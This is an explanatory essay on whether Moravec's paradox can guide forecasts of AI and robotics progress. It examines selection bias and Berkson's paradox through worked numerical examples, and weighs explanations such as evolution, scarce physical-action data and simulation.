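# Forecasting AI progress from the tasks already solved, and selection bias in predictions about robots

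## Moravec's paradox and forecasts from solved tasks

People who plan around artificial intelligence (AI), such as a ministry budgeting for retraining or a student choosing between accountancy and plumbing, have to guess which abilities machines will gain next. Their main evidence is what machines can do now. The best-known rule for turning that evidence into a forecast is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to the paradox, tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Forecasters use it to predict that reasoning will be automated early and physical work late.

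Brundage (2015) argued in *Modeling Progress in AI* that a plausible sequence in which tasks become easy to automate would help the public and policymakers, even without dates. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, doubts that the paradox provides a reliable one. He says that nobody has ever tested it, and that relying on it has made people alarmed about imminent superhuman reasoning and falsely reassured about robots.

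### Three inferences from the list

Entries on a list of solved tasks vary in quality. A task is solved when a machine has done it at a stated success rate under stated conditions, so a single success is only a demonstration. Forecasters also speak of milestones, which are named tasks whose first achievement they can date and compare with a prediction.

One way to forecast from the list of solved tasks is to generalize from a single entry. For example, someone might see a program play chess, conclude that it can reason, and expect it to handle law or medicine soon. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long complained that when people hear a machine has performed some task, they credit it with a general competence and usually overestimate it wildly. The habit is natural because it works on people. In a 2017 essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks pointed out that we use a person's performance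 at one task to estimate how that person would do at many others. Someone who can translate a contract from Russian can almost certainly order lunch in Russian, but nothing guarantees that a machine with the first skill has the second.

Mitchell (2021) discusses the same error in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* under an older name, the "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term for the belief that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a single line to true AI. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

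Chess is a closed domain, meaning that its rules are fixed and fully stated, while legal practice is an open domain, which has no such rules. In Narayanan's experience, many AI researchers apply conclusions from chess to law and scientific research. One reason those conclusions may not hold there, he suggests, is that a chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which moves won, but nobody can give a program quick and accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. Success on a second task does not necessarily justify the forecast either. Brundage gives the example of a customer service job that needs both language and perception. If one system handles language well and another handles perception well, it remains an open question whether anyone can combine them in a single agent that does the job. Generalizing from solved tasks is less of a stretch for a general-purpose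 model trained on broad data than it was for a chess program, but how much less has to be measured.

Other forecasters assume that if no robot can do a task yet, such as folding laundry, none will do it soon. Narayanan says this reasoning gives "false comfort". His counterexample is computer vision, which people cited as persistently hard for machines until deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data) changed that around 2012.

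Gaps can close much faster than that. In *On logic and generative AI*, the logicians Gurevich and Blass (2024) describe asking Google's Gemini chatbot in late April 2024 how many animals there would be in a closed space after someone put in two of one kind and three of another. Gemini answered five, and gave the same answer when asked about the total a month later, missing the chance that some animals might eat the others or have young. When they tried again in early May, the answers had improved, although a milder form of the weakness remained. This is an anecdote about one chatbot and a couple of puzzles, so it doesn't show how often gaps close. Other gaps stay open for years. In 1988 Moravec hoped that the simple cleaning and security robots of the day would lead to machines that roamed the house freely. In a preface he put online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he conceded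 that there were still none. He explained that the first machines had not attracted customers and the companies had failed. A forecaster who knows only that a task is missing from the list of solved ones can't tell whether the gap will last a week or decades.

The most ambitious inference is from the order in which computers have solved tasks so far to the order in which they will solve the rest. Its clearest statement is in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), which describes a "landscape of human competence" with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Moravec compared computer performance to a slow flood that had covered the lowlands half a century earlier and was then reaching the foothills. He expected it to cover the peaks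 within another half century.

In the same article, Moravec reported that the computing power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990, and that chess was the most visible exception because its prestige attracted machines and money from large computer companies. Chess may therefore have come early partly because of this investment, which is a reason to distrust the picture.

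Rival rules also give rival orders. In 2016 the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng suggested that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. Mitchell quotes this as a case of underestimating how complex unconscious perception is. Recognising a face takes well under a second, so Ng's rule puts it near the front of the queue, while Moravec's paradox puts it near the back. (On laundry the two rules do not collide, since Ng was speaking only of mental tasks.)

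### Moravec's statement and its two versions

The passage usually cited comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Gurevich and Blass reproduce it at length. Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He was partly defending his profession. In the early 1970s, he recalled, some builders of successful reasoning programs suspected that robotics was going badly because of the people it attracted. He thought the growing number of demonstrations had settled the matter, but these covered only tasks that researchers had tried.

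Moravec had first-hand experience with the robotics half of that list. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) recounts that early hand-eye systems used more powerful computers than the earlier programs for chess, geometry and calculus, but could only sometimes locate and grab a block, even with bright cubes on a dark tabletop. The Stanford Cart, a camera-guided vehicle he worked on, computed for about 15 minutes before each one-metre move, so it took about five hours to cross a large room.

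From this experience Moravec concluded that perception and movement need vastly more computing than the kinds of reasoning that early AI programs did, which is the original version of the paradox. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, had already estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-point image every second. A PDP-10, the standard laboratory computer of the time, needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow. He divided this by ten because a program could skip some operations, and concluded that matching human vision would take roughly 100,000 PDP-10s.

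In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec wrote that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level with people in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

The original version of the paradox blames a shortage of computing, which cheaper computers can cure, so it implies a date by which the problem should end. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec's own account of his forecasts, explains how he estimated that date. He scaled up from the retina to the whole brain, arrived at 10 trillion operations a second, and projected from the falling price of computing that a $10,000 machine would reach this level by about 2020 or 2030. The brain figure was uncertain, and it rose tenfold when he later scaled by volume instead of by number of neurons. But his argument clearly predicts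 progress in robotics, unlike the one that people now use his name for. In 1991 he expected general-purpose robots to start work in factories, and eventually in some households, between about 2000 and 2010, with robots that reason like people following between 2030 and 2040.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disputed the original version of Moravec's argument almost immediately. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would yield human-level vision, even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. If McCarthy was right, progress depended on new ideas, and we can't predict when those will come from the trend in computer prices.

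Another difficulty, which Moravec's later figures illustrate, is that the computing power a task takes depends on how well the machine has to do it. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, at about 3 million MIPS when playing chess. He estimated that matching the human retina would take 1,000 MIPS and finding three-dimensional objects in clutter 10,000. Champion chess therefore took about 300 times as much computing power as his estimate for finding objects. Chess had seemed to need little because the early programs played at a modest standard or worse (Moravec says that one from 1958 "played atrociously").

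The popular version of the paradox leaves out the computation and claims that, in general, the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines, and vice versa. Moravec sometimes leaned toward this view himself, as when he wrote in 1991 that reasoning is "much easier than perceiving and acting" in an absolute sense. Later authors state it without reservation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives locomotion as an example of a task that is easy for people and difficult for computers, and chess as an example of the opposite. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) uses the idea as the basis for a measure of how exposed American jobs are to AI.

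The examples used to illustrate the paradox have broadened since Moravec wrote about perception and mobility. Mitchell's 2021 list of the hardest challenges for machines also includes carrying on a conversation, which fewer people would list now that chatbots are common.

The difference between the two versions matters most for a task like arguing a case in court, which is hard for people and has little to do with seeing or moving. The popular version implies that such a task should be easy for machines, but the original does not, because it was based on programs that solved puzzles and played board games. Engineers can test the original by measuring how much computing a given skill takes. Testing the popular version requires a fair sample of tasks, and critics such as Narayanan object that the pattern comes from researchers' choice of tasks. Defenders reply that natural selection has had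 far longer to refine seeing and walking than abstract thought.

Others made similar observations. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, Marvin Minsky (1986) described how he, Seymour Papert and their students spent years on a robot that built towers from children's blocks. They needed hundreds of small programs, and even stopping the robot from extending the tower with blocks already in it was a problem. Minsky concluded that everyday problems were often more complicated than the puzzles adults think hard, and he thought we fail to notice this because "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Steven Pinker put the popular version this way in 1994: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He then predicted that stock analysts were in danger from machines and that gardeners were safe for decades. But in a 1983 chapter quoted in the encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox*, the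 AI pioneer Allen Newell was already calling it a myth that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and recognition very difficult.

### Difficulty and bias

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people. Researchers can measure it by how long the task takes, how much training it needs or how often people fail at it. Multiplying 23 by 78 in one's head is hard by the first measure. Gurevich and Blass repeat the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that a friend asked to do this while walking will almost certainly stop in his tracks. A task can be easy by one measure and hard by another. Adults walk without thinking about it, but a child needs about a year of growth and many falls to learn how.

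Machine difficulty is how hard a task is for the AI systems of a stated date. The date matters because tasks get easier for machines as the systems improve. In 1992, according to Moravec, a leading Carnegie Mellon program needed a workstation and special signal-processing circuitry to take dictation with a vocabulary of several thousand words. Ordinary phones now take dictation.

Selection bias is a false pattern that arises because the cases examined were not a fair sample of all cases, and it can mislead even a careful analyst. For example, old houses seem better built than new ones partly because the badly built old ones have fallen down. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, as when flying feels more dangerous in the week after a plane crash. This error comes from memory rather than from how the cases were collected,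 so it can mislead even someone who has a fair sample. A forecaster who thinks about robots by recalling robot videos is open to both errors, since somebody chose which videos to publish and the striking ones are the easiest to remember.

### Terms from robotics

"Physical work" covers at least two kinds of skill, locomotion (moving the robot's own body, as in walking, running or dancing) and manipulation (handling objects, as in folding, pouring or turning a key). In his 1988 sentence, Moravec mentions mobility but not manipulation, whereas the household examples people now attach to his name, such as folding clothes, are mostly manipulation. Progress in one skill doesn't necessarily bring progress in the other, since a robot that can dance may not have useful hands.

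One way robots learn such skills is simulation training. A control program practises in a software model of the robot and its surroundings, where it can fail thousands of times without breaking anything. Engineers then load the trained program onto the real robot. Moravec foresaw this in 1991, when he described a kitchen robot that rehearses making beef Stroganoff in simulation and learns from each time its elbow hits a simulated cabinet. How well the method works depends on how closely the simulation matches the real world.

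In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely. Engineers record the camera images and the movements to use as training data. Robots that appear to act on their own are sometimes teleoperated, and a viewer may be unable to tell from a video.

A robot foundation model is trained on data from many robot tasks, and engineers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples of a new task. To teach it to fold towels, a laboratory might record some hours of people folding towels by teleoperating a robot, then fine-tune the model on those recordings. A video of the resulting robot would show it folding towels, but not how many hours of examples it needed or whether it could fold a shirt.

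## How the choice of tasks can create the pattern

People inferred Moravec's paradox from examples such as chess and walking, not from measurements of a random sample of tasks, so selection bias could have produced it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), Narayanan argues that it did. He thinks the paradox reflects what AI researchers find worth working on and cannot predict which problems will be easy or hard for machines.

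### Narayanan's four cells

Narayanan would test the paradox by taking a sample of tasks and plotting how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for AI. If the paradox is true, the points should slope downwards. But it is hard to decide which tasks belong in the sample. To show why this matters, he divides tasks into four cells, with examples in each.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
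|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered ancient scripts; building a Dyson sphere (an imagined structure that would enclose a star to collect its energy) |

Tasks that are easy for both humans and machines get little attention because there is nothing to discover. Programmers solve thousands of them every day and build the solutions into larger systems. Tasks that are hard for both get little attention because researchers have almost no progress to report. Some of these tasks attract junk research, but others tend to debunk it quickly.

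Researchers have good reasons to care about the other two cells. Soccer is a good test of progress because children can play it, which shows that the skill is possible, and machines can't yet play it well. Web search interests researchers for commercial reasons. No person could read billions of pages, so a machine that can makes people much more productive, and companies keep paying to make search faster and cheaper even though machines are already good at it.

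Someone who surveys the tasks that AI researchers talk about will therefore find many like soccer and web search and few like tic-tac-toe or building a Dyson sphere. If the survey includes no tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both, the paradox becomes true by construction. Every remaining task that is easy for people is then hard for machines, whatever the full range of tasks looks like.

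Narayanan also mentions an example that makes the paradox feel obvious. For a robot built to beat grandmasters at chess, working out the moves is easy and physically moving the pieces is hard. People find the reverse, so the example shows both kinds of mismatch in a single game. That makes it memorable, but it still covers only two tasks.

In an older version of the argument, which circulated on an internet forum, the pattern comes from memory rather than research agendas. We expect some tasks to be easy for a computer and others to be difficult, and we forget the cases where we turn out to be right. We remember that a computer can multiply enormous numbers and can't tidy a bedroom, but we don't bother to mention that it can add two single-digit numbers or that it struggles to forecast a war. This is an example of the availability heuristic, and it could mislead even someone who had never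 read a research paper.

The forum version also differs in predicting little or no correlation between human and machine difficulty across the full range of tasks. If so, learning that a task is easy for people would tell us almost nothing about how hard it is for machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, describes the paradox itself in similar terms, saying that human difficulty "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI. He gives the example that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not mark out each cat in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s. A weak correlation is a much more modest claim than a reversal, and would justify a forecaster in ignoring human difficulty rather than predicting that tasks hard for people will be easy for machines.

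### Berkson's paradox

Statisticians call the general effect Berkson's paradox, after the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). Snoep, Morabia and colleagues (2014), in *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy*, summarise his point that two diseases that are independent in the general population can look associated in a study of hospital patients.

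In a hospital ward where every patient has a broken leg, pneumonia or both, any patient without a broken leg must have pneumonia. A patient with a broken leg would be there anyway, so he is no more likely to have pneumonia than someone outside the hospital. A doctor who looked only at this ward might conclude that breaking a leg protects people from pneumonia. To correct the mistake, the doctor would have to include the people at home who have neither condition.

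The same effect can occur without illness. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prestigious school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated among children in general but strongly related among the pupils, because a pupil with poor marks probably got in by being good at games. This problem is also called "collider bias" because two things "collide" by both affecting whether a case enters the sample. Studying only the sample distorts the relationship between them.

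The distortion can even reverse a relationship. Griffith and colleagues discuss an app that people in Britain used during the pandemic to report their symptoms and medicines. Users who took ACE inhibitors, a common blood pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19. In an earlier, smaller set of the app's data, their odds had been more than four times as high. But among users who had been tested for the virus, the drugs appeared mildly protective. The app's researchers found that non-random participation was enough to explain the association. Patients who take these drugs may worry more about their health and so be keener to use the app, and people with symptoms may be more likely to remember to fill it in.

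Narayanan's argument most resembles one that a statistician recalls in *Observations by a statistical watchdog*. In the 1950s a well-known professor, Henschen, claimed from autopsy records that people with hardened arteries were less likely to have cancer. The statistician and a physician, Willem van der Linden, made up a numerical example in which the two diseases were unrelated among the living. The same pattern appeared among the dead, only because the diseases killed at different rates. Their example removed the reason for believing Henschen, but it couldn't show that he was wrong, because the autopsies didn't rule out that hardened arteries protected people from cancer.

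### An example with 400 tasks

The same kind of example works for tasks. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 400 tasks and people notice 10% of those on which human and machine difficulty match and 90% of those on which they don't.

| Kind of task | All tasks | Share noticed | Noticed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| Hard for both | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| Easy only for people | 50 | 90% | 45 |
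| Easy only for machines | 50 | 90% | 45 |

The usual correlation for two yes-or-no properties is phi, which runs from −1 (always opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to +1 (always the same). To calculate it, multiply the two matching counts together, subtract the product of the two mismatched counts, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals (tasks easy for people, hard for people, easy for machines and hard for machines). In the full set each of those totals is 200, so

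phi = (150 × 150 − 50 × 50) / (200 × 200) = +0.5.

In the noticed set each total is 60, and

phi = (15 × 15 − 45 × 45) / (60 × 60) = −0.5.

In this imaginary world, tasks that are easy for people tend to be easy for machines too, but anyone who relies on the tasks they have noticed believes the opposite. For a forecaster, the most important difference is in how many of the tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. The share is 25% (50 tasks) among all 200 tasks that are easy for people, but 75% (45 tasks) among the 60 that people have noticed.

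Epidemiologists have calculated how uneven selection must be to create this pattern in a similar problem. Chin, Foxman and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for viral co-infection studies in human populations*, examine studies that test whether catching one respiratory virus makes a person less likely to have another. These studies often use patients who came to a clinic with symptoms, so they include few people with neither virus, much as the hospital ward lacked healthy people.

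Chin and colleagues work with the odds ratio, another measure of how far two things go together. In the example of the 400 tasks, the odds that machines find a task easy are 150 to 50 if people find it easy, and 50 to 150 if people find it hard. The first odds are nine times the second, so the odds ratio is 9. A ratio of 1 would mean no relationship, and anything below 1 would mean a reversal. The ratio in the sample equals the true ratio multiplied by a selection factor, M, which depends only on how likely each kind of case is to enter the sample:

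M = (share of easy-for-both noticed × share of hard-for-both noticed) / (share of easy-only-for-people noticed × share of easy-only-for-machines noticed).

Here M is (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9), or 1/81. Multiplying 9 by 1/81 gives 1/9, which is the odds ratio among the noticed tasks.

If people noticed 30% of the matching tasks instead of 10%, there would be 45 noticed tasks of each kind and no correlation. So with these 400 tasks, the correlation changes sign only if people notice mismatches more than three times as readily as matches. That seems plausible, since people rarely discuss tasks like tic-tac-toe, but nobody has measured it.

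The same example is a reason for caution about Erdil's weak correlation. If the observations he has in mind came from tasks that researchers noticed because they were surprising, the correlation across all tasks would be more positive than the observed one. In the example, the correlation is zero among the noticed tasks and +0.5 among all tasks.

An unfair sample doesn't always create a false reversal, though. Chin and colleagues describe a case where each virus makes a person ten times as likely to have symptoms, and both together make it a hundred times as likely. M is then 1 and the odds ratio is correct, even though the clinic's patients are very different from the general population. The equivalent for AI would be a press that reported what machines could do and ignored what they couldn't. If people noticed 90% of the tasks that are easy for machines and 10% of the rest, regardless of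 human difficulty, the odds ratio would still be 9. The forecaster's number would still be wrong, but in the opposite direction, with under 4% of the noticed tasks that are easy for people being hard for machines. Selection can create a false Moravec's paradox only if people are especially likely to notice tasks that are easy for humans and hard for machines, or the reverse.

The pattern can also arise from less neglect than Narayanan claims. Suppose that researchers ignore all the tasks that are easy for both and pay full attention to the rest. Phi across the remaining 250 tasks is −0.25, so neglect of these easy tasks is enough to reverse the sign, and that part of his account is difficult to dispute. Researchers probably don't ignore problems that are hard for both. Scientists worked for decades on predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, while it was hard for everyone.

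### Whether researchers really chose this way

Narayanan supports his account with examples but does not count what researchers have studied. Some historical support comes from Allen Newell, the AI pioneer who called machines' superiority at reasoning a myth. He gave his explanation in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1982), which came out as a book chapter in 1983, well before Moravec's *Mind Children*.

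According to Newell, the people trying to build intelligent machines split into two camps between about 1955 and 1965. One camp wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. The other built systems based on continuous quantities, often with the brain as a model, and worked on recognising printed characters, speech and images. The symbol camp became the field of AI. Its members thought recognition tasks had little intellectual depth compared with their own, and Newell says the myth grew up "just because of that". The two camps ended up mostly in different university departments, and by 1971 the main international AI conference had decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

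A rule like that affects what ends up on a list of AI's achievements. If an engineer in 1972 had built a machine that read printed digits well, a task people find easy, the result would probably have appeared somewhere other than that list. Newell also observes that each camp worked on the tasks its own kind of system could approach most easily. So the symbol camp found theorems easier than vision partly because its programs worked by manipulating symbols.

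Newell's account doesn't fully match Narayanan's. The researchers Newell describes sorted tasks by method and prestige, and didn't look for mismatches between people and machines. By his dating, recognition also returned to AI through robotics from about 1965, so the exclusion was never complete. He warned readers that he was both a participant and a partisan in some of this history.

Newell does describe another habit that would draw attention to mismatches. He says sceptics denied machines whichever mental abilities seemed problematic at the time, such as purpose in the 1940s and intelligence in the 1950s. In the 1960s, after programs had begun to solve problems, people said that machines might do that but could never really learn. If the debate keeps moving to whatever machines can't yet do, there will always be new examples of things that people do easily and machines don't.

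Tasks can also become famous when they change cells. In the 1950s, chess was hard for both people and machines. It became the standard example of a task that is easy only for machines because programs got better at it. Anyone who collects famous AI successes is collecting tasks that have left the hard-for-both cell, and can easily forget how many remain in it.

### Unproven or false

Suppose that Moravec's paradox is true. Of 400 tasks, 50 are easy for both people and machines, 50 are hard for both, 150 are easy only for people and 150 are easy only for machines, so phi is −0.5. Suppose also that people notice 30% of each kind. They then notice 15, 15, 45 and 45 tasks, the same numbers as in the earlier example, where the paradox was false and attention was biased. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by studying only the noticed tasks.

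So Narayanan is justified in saying that the familiar examples don't establish the paradox. But the selection argument doesn't support his further claim that the paradox has no predictive power, or the forum version's claim that the correlation should be near zero. The argument is compatible with any correlation across all tasks, including a strongly negative one. Narayanan has other reasons for his view, including doubts about the evolutionary explanation, but these have to be judged separately. Settling the question requires choosing tasks without regard to how machines do on them and then measuring both kinds of difficulty, which some researchers have since tried. Griffith and colleagues similarly say that the best remedy in medicine is to sample properly at the start.

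Another problem is that nobody knows what "all tasks" means. Narayanan rightly says that each of the matching cells contains an endless number of tasks, so we can't simply count them. Judging the brightness of an image could be one task, or a separate task for every kind of image. A critic could push the correlation as close to +1 as he liked by splitting the tasks in both matching cells finely enough, and a defender could push it towards −1 by splitting the tasks in both mismatched cells. A ministry worried about employment can avoid this problem by weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them at work, but there is no obvious equivalent for general claims about what is hard for machines.

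The choice of population also affects which number a forecaster should use. Griffith and colleagues point out that a biased sample can still predict well for cases that were selected in the same way. A model that predicts positive COVID-19 tests in London should work in the north-east of England if people get tested for the same reasons in both places. It will do worse at predicting who has the disease in the whole population.

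If a forecaster's questions come from the pool of noticed tasks, the right rate to use is 75% rather than 25%. For example, a quiz author might pick well-known tasks that people find easy and ask which ones machines still struggle with. A contestant who trusts Moravec's paradox will do better on this quiz than one who has corrected for selection bias. The ministry should use 25%, because its list comes from everything workers do, including the dull parts.

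This defence of the paradox weakens when the questions are about the future. People can only favour mismatched tasks if they know how machines perform on them. If no machine has tried a task, the question's writer can't have picked it for being a mismatch. She may have picked it because it resembles earlier mismatches, as folding laundry resembles other household chores that robots fail at. The 75% might then carry over to some extent, but how far would depend on how well the resemblance predicts difficulty, which is what the forecaster wanted to know.

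### Tasks that are hard for both

Narayanan's weakest examples are in the hard-for-both cell. He says computer scientists have proved thousands of problems "NP-complete", and that this gives strong mathematical reasons to think they will always be hard for AI. Roughly, a problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, and a fast way to solve it would also give fast ways to solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Most experts believe no such fast method exists, though nobody has proved it.

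But the theory concerns worst cases. It is about methods that must solve every instance of a problem exactly, including the hardest, as the instances grow without limit. Ordinary instances can be much easier. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, one form of which is to decide whether any route through a list of cities is shorter than a given length. Software that plans a van's route through fifty stops will usually find the shortest route or one very close to it, and will do so faster and better than a dispatcher with a map. In practice, this task is like web search, hard for people and easy for machines. Narayanan himself says that researchers work on easier, approximate versions of these problems, and those are generally the versions businesses need.

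A defender of the paradox could reasonably exclude some of his other examples on different grounds, because forecasts of automation concern things that people can already do. Stock prices and hit songs may be hard to predict because the necessary information doesn't exist yet, and an ancient script may be unreadable because too little of it survives. Building Dyson spheres is not a job that anyone could lose to automation.

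That would shrink the hard-for-both cell without emptying it. Running a company and arguing a case in court are hard for people, though people do both, and Narayanan thinks that machines are still far from replacing human experts in such open domains. People who rate current AI systems more highly would count some of this work as easy for machines. In the example of the 400 tasks, cutting the hard-for-both cell from 150 to 50 would lower phi from +0.5 to +0.25. The argument about selection would still hold, but the positive correlation hidden by biased attention would be weaker.

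### More than one scale of difficulty

Everything so far treats difficulty as a single quantity. A reader of the forum post objected that this is the real mistake, because tasks make several kinds of demand, each with its own scale. A scale can cover a huge range, with human abilities falling in only a narrow band.

He illustrated this with made-up ratings on scales from 0 to 10, where each step means roughly ten times as much of whatever the task demands. People find a symbol-handling task with three items easy (0.5) and one with thirty items very difficult (1.5). They find an object-recognition task rated 8 easy and one rated 9 difficult. The gap between easy and difficult feels about the same to a person in both cases, but the whole human range for symbols lies far below the range for vision.

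A machine that can manage anything up to 5 on either scale handles both symbol tasks and fails both vision tasks. This puts one task in each of Narayanan's four cells, so the correlation is zero. An enthusiast for the paradox will mention the thirty symbols and the easy object, and will have described the machine accurately. If engineers improve the machine until it reaches 8.5, it will recognise the easy object but still fail on the difficult one. The only task still hard for the machine is then also hard for people, and phi rises to about +0.58. On this view, the correlation changes as machines improve, even when people always choose the tasks fairly.

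The objection also suggests a better way to forecast. The kind of task would be a more useful guide than how hard people find it, but within one kind of task, human difficulty would give the right order, with the easier objects coming first. Another participant in the discussion offered protein folding as an example. As far as he knew, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, made its mistakes on proteins that were truly difficult or unknown, and few or none on proteins that a graduate student could have got right at a glance. He gave no figures to support this, and the ratings of 0.5 and 8 are invented. The objection needs some independent reason to believe that recognising a cup demands so much more than keeping track of thirty symbols.

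## Why some tasks may really be harder for machines

People who believe that recognising a cup is far harder for a machine than keeping track of thirty symbols usually cite evolution as the reason. Others point to the scarcity of records of physical action, to what engineers can simulate, to how easily a computer can check an answer, or to skills that people cannot put into words. If any of these explanations is right, some kinds of task really are harder for machines, and biased attention can't be the only reason they seem harder. But the explanations lead to different predictions about what machines will master next.

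### Evolution

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan quotes Moravec's 1988 explanation. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for about a billion years, so people are superb at both and don't notice the effort. Abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and it feels hard because we are still bad at it. A machine inherits neither skill, so its builders face the true difficulty of both. On this account, machines should master recently evolved skills before ancient ones.

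Erdil thinks the age of a skill can't by itself explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that being better at the skill must have helped an animal survive and reproduce. Communicating well is of little use when the rest of the species communicates badly, so natural selection did little to improve it before humans evolved.

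Erdil estimates that the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses (the connections between brain cells), each firing 1 to 100 times a second, do the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is similar to one high-end AI chip. Over the billion or so seconds before a person turns 30, that adds up to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems had already matched this by 2024, and had learned from much more data. People still beat them at many tasks, so Erdil infers that the brain has better ways of learning those tasks. The human genome can't contain the skills themselves, because it holds less than a gigabyte and the strengths of all those synapses would fill about 100,000 gigabytes. Evolution could have encoded a good design for learning a skill, but only if the skill was both old and valuable, as seeing and moving are.

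Erdil therefore expects early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research), software engineering, novels, music and digital art. He expects the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He leaves teachers and pharmacists out of that group because their jobs, though also done in person, need little dexterity. As a rough measure for forecasters, he suggests the gap between the typical person and the best after equal training. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, whereas nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's. A wide gap suggests that natural selection has not perfected the skill and that machines will master it sooner.

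The measure depends on how one describes the skill. One reader of the essay objected that Olympic gymnasts are vastly better than everyone else at controlling their muscles. Another replied that our ancestors walked and ran but didn't do gymnastics, and that an ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about 4.5 times the record time but couldn't beat a chess champion even with 4.5 times as long to think. Erdil's argument is also somewhat circular. He concedes that it assumes evolution had room to keep improving the old skills, and he believes this partly because AI systems do badly at some tasks, which is what he set out to explain.

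Narayanan disputes the other half of the account, that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which in the 1970s worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs fail outside closed domains because open ones require common sense, which even believers in the paradox consider hard for machines. Moravec accepted that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of the physical world supports it. Narayanan speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without that support. If so, machines should master law and science late, even though people took them up recently.

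In 2026, language models that had never moved a physical object proved new theorems, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this objection. Narayanan could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, and that the models learned from human writing much of what people had learned through their bodies.

### Scarce records of physical action

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the paradox as a problem of "data sparsity". Language models learned from the web, the company argues, but nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could explain it anyway. If this is right, a machine can learn a physical skill once somebody has recorded enough examples of it, and a model that has already learned many varied movements should need fewer examples of each new one. The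 company's own tests fit this explanation, although it has a commercial interest in it because it sells robot foundation models trained this way. Its model learned several household tasks from a few hours of examples each, while a model without the earlier robot training learned none of them.

Forecasters who accept the explanation should look at which tasks companies are recording. An article on humanoid robots in the Hindustan Times describes Asimov, a San Francisco start-up that pays people to wear sensors while they work and runs a cleaning service that records its cleaners. AgiBot, in Shanghai, has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people steer robots through chores in settings including a mock convenience store. Robots should then learn to clean kitchens and stock shelves before they learn trades that nobody records, such as boiler repair.

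Computer vision is a point in favour of data over evolution. Sight is ancient, yet machines improved sharply at recognising objects around 2012, and the web is full of labelled photographs. (Narayanan attributes the timing to graphics chips.)

### What engineers can simulate

A robot can also practise without records of people doing the task, if engineers can build a good enough simulation. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". A dancing robot mainly has to predict how its own body will move, while a robot that picks things up also has to predict how a pillow, a bag of crisps or a glass of water will respond, and each responds differently.

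Simulation already works well for walking and running. According to the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), engineers now widely use control programs trained entirely in simulation, where the programs try movements and receive rewards for good ones. An important step was to measure how the robot's real motors respond and copy that behaviour into the simulation. The program could then run on the real machine without further training. These programs are also small, with fewer than 10 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a large language model.

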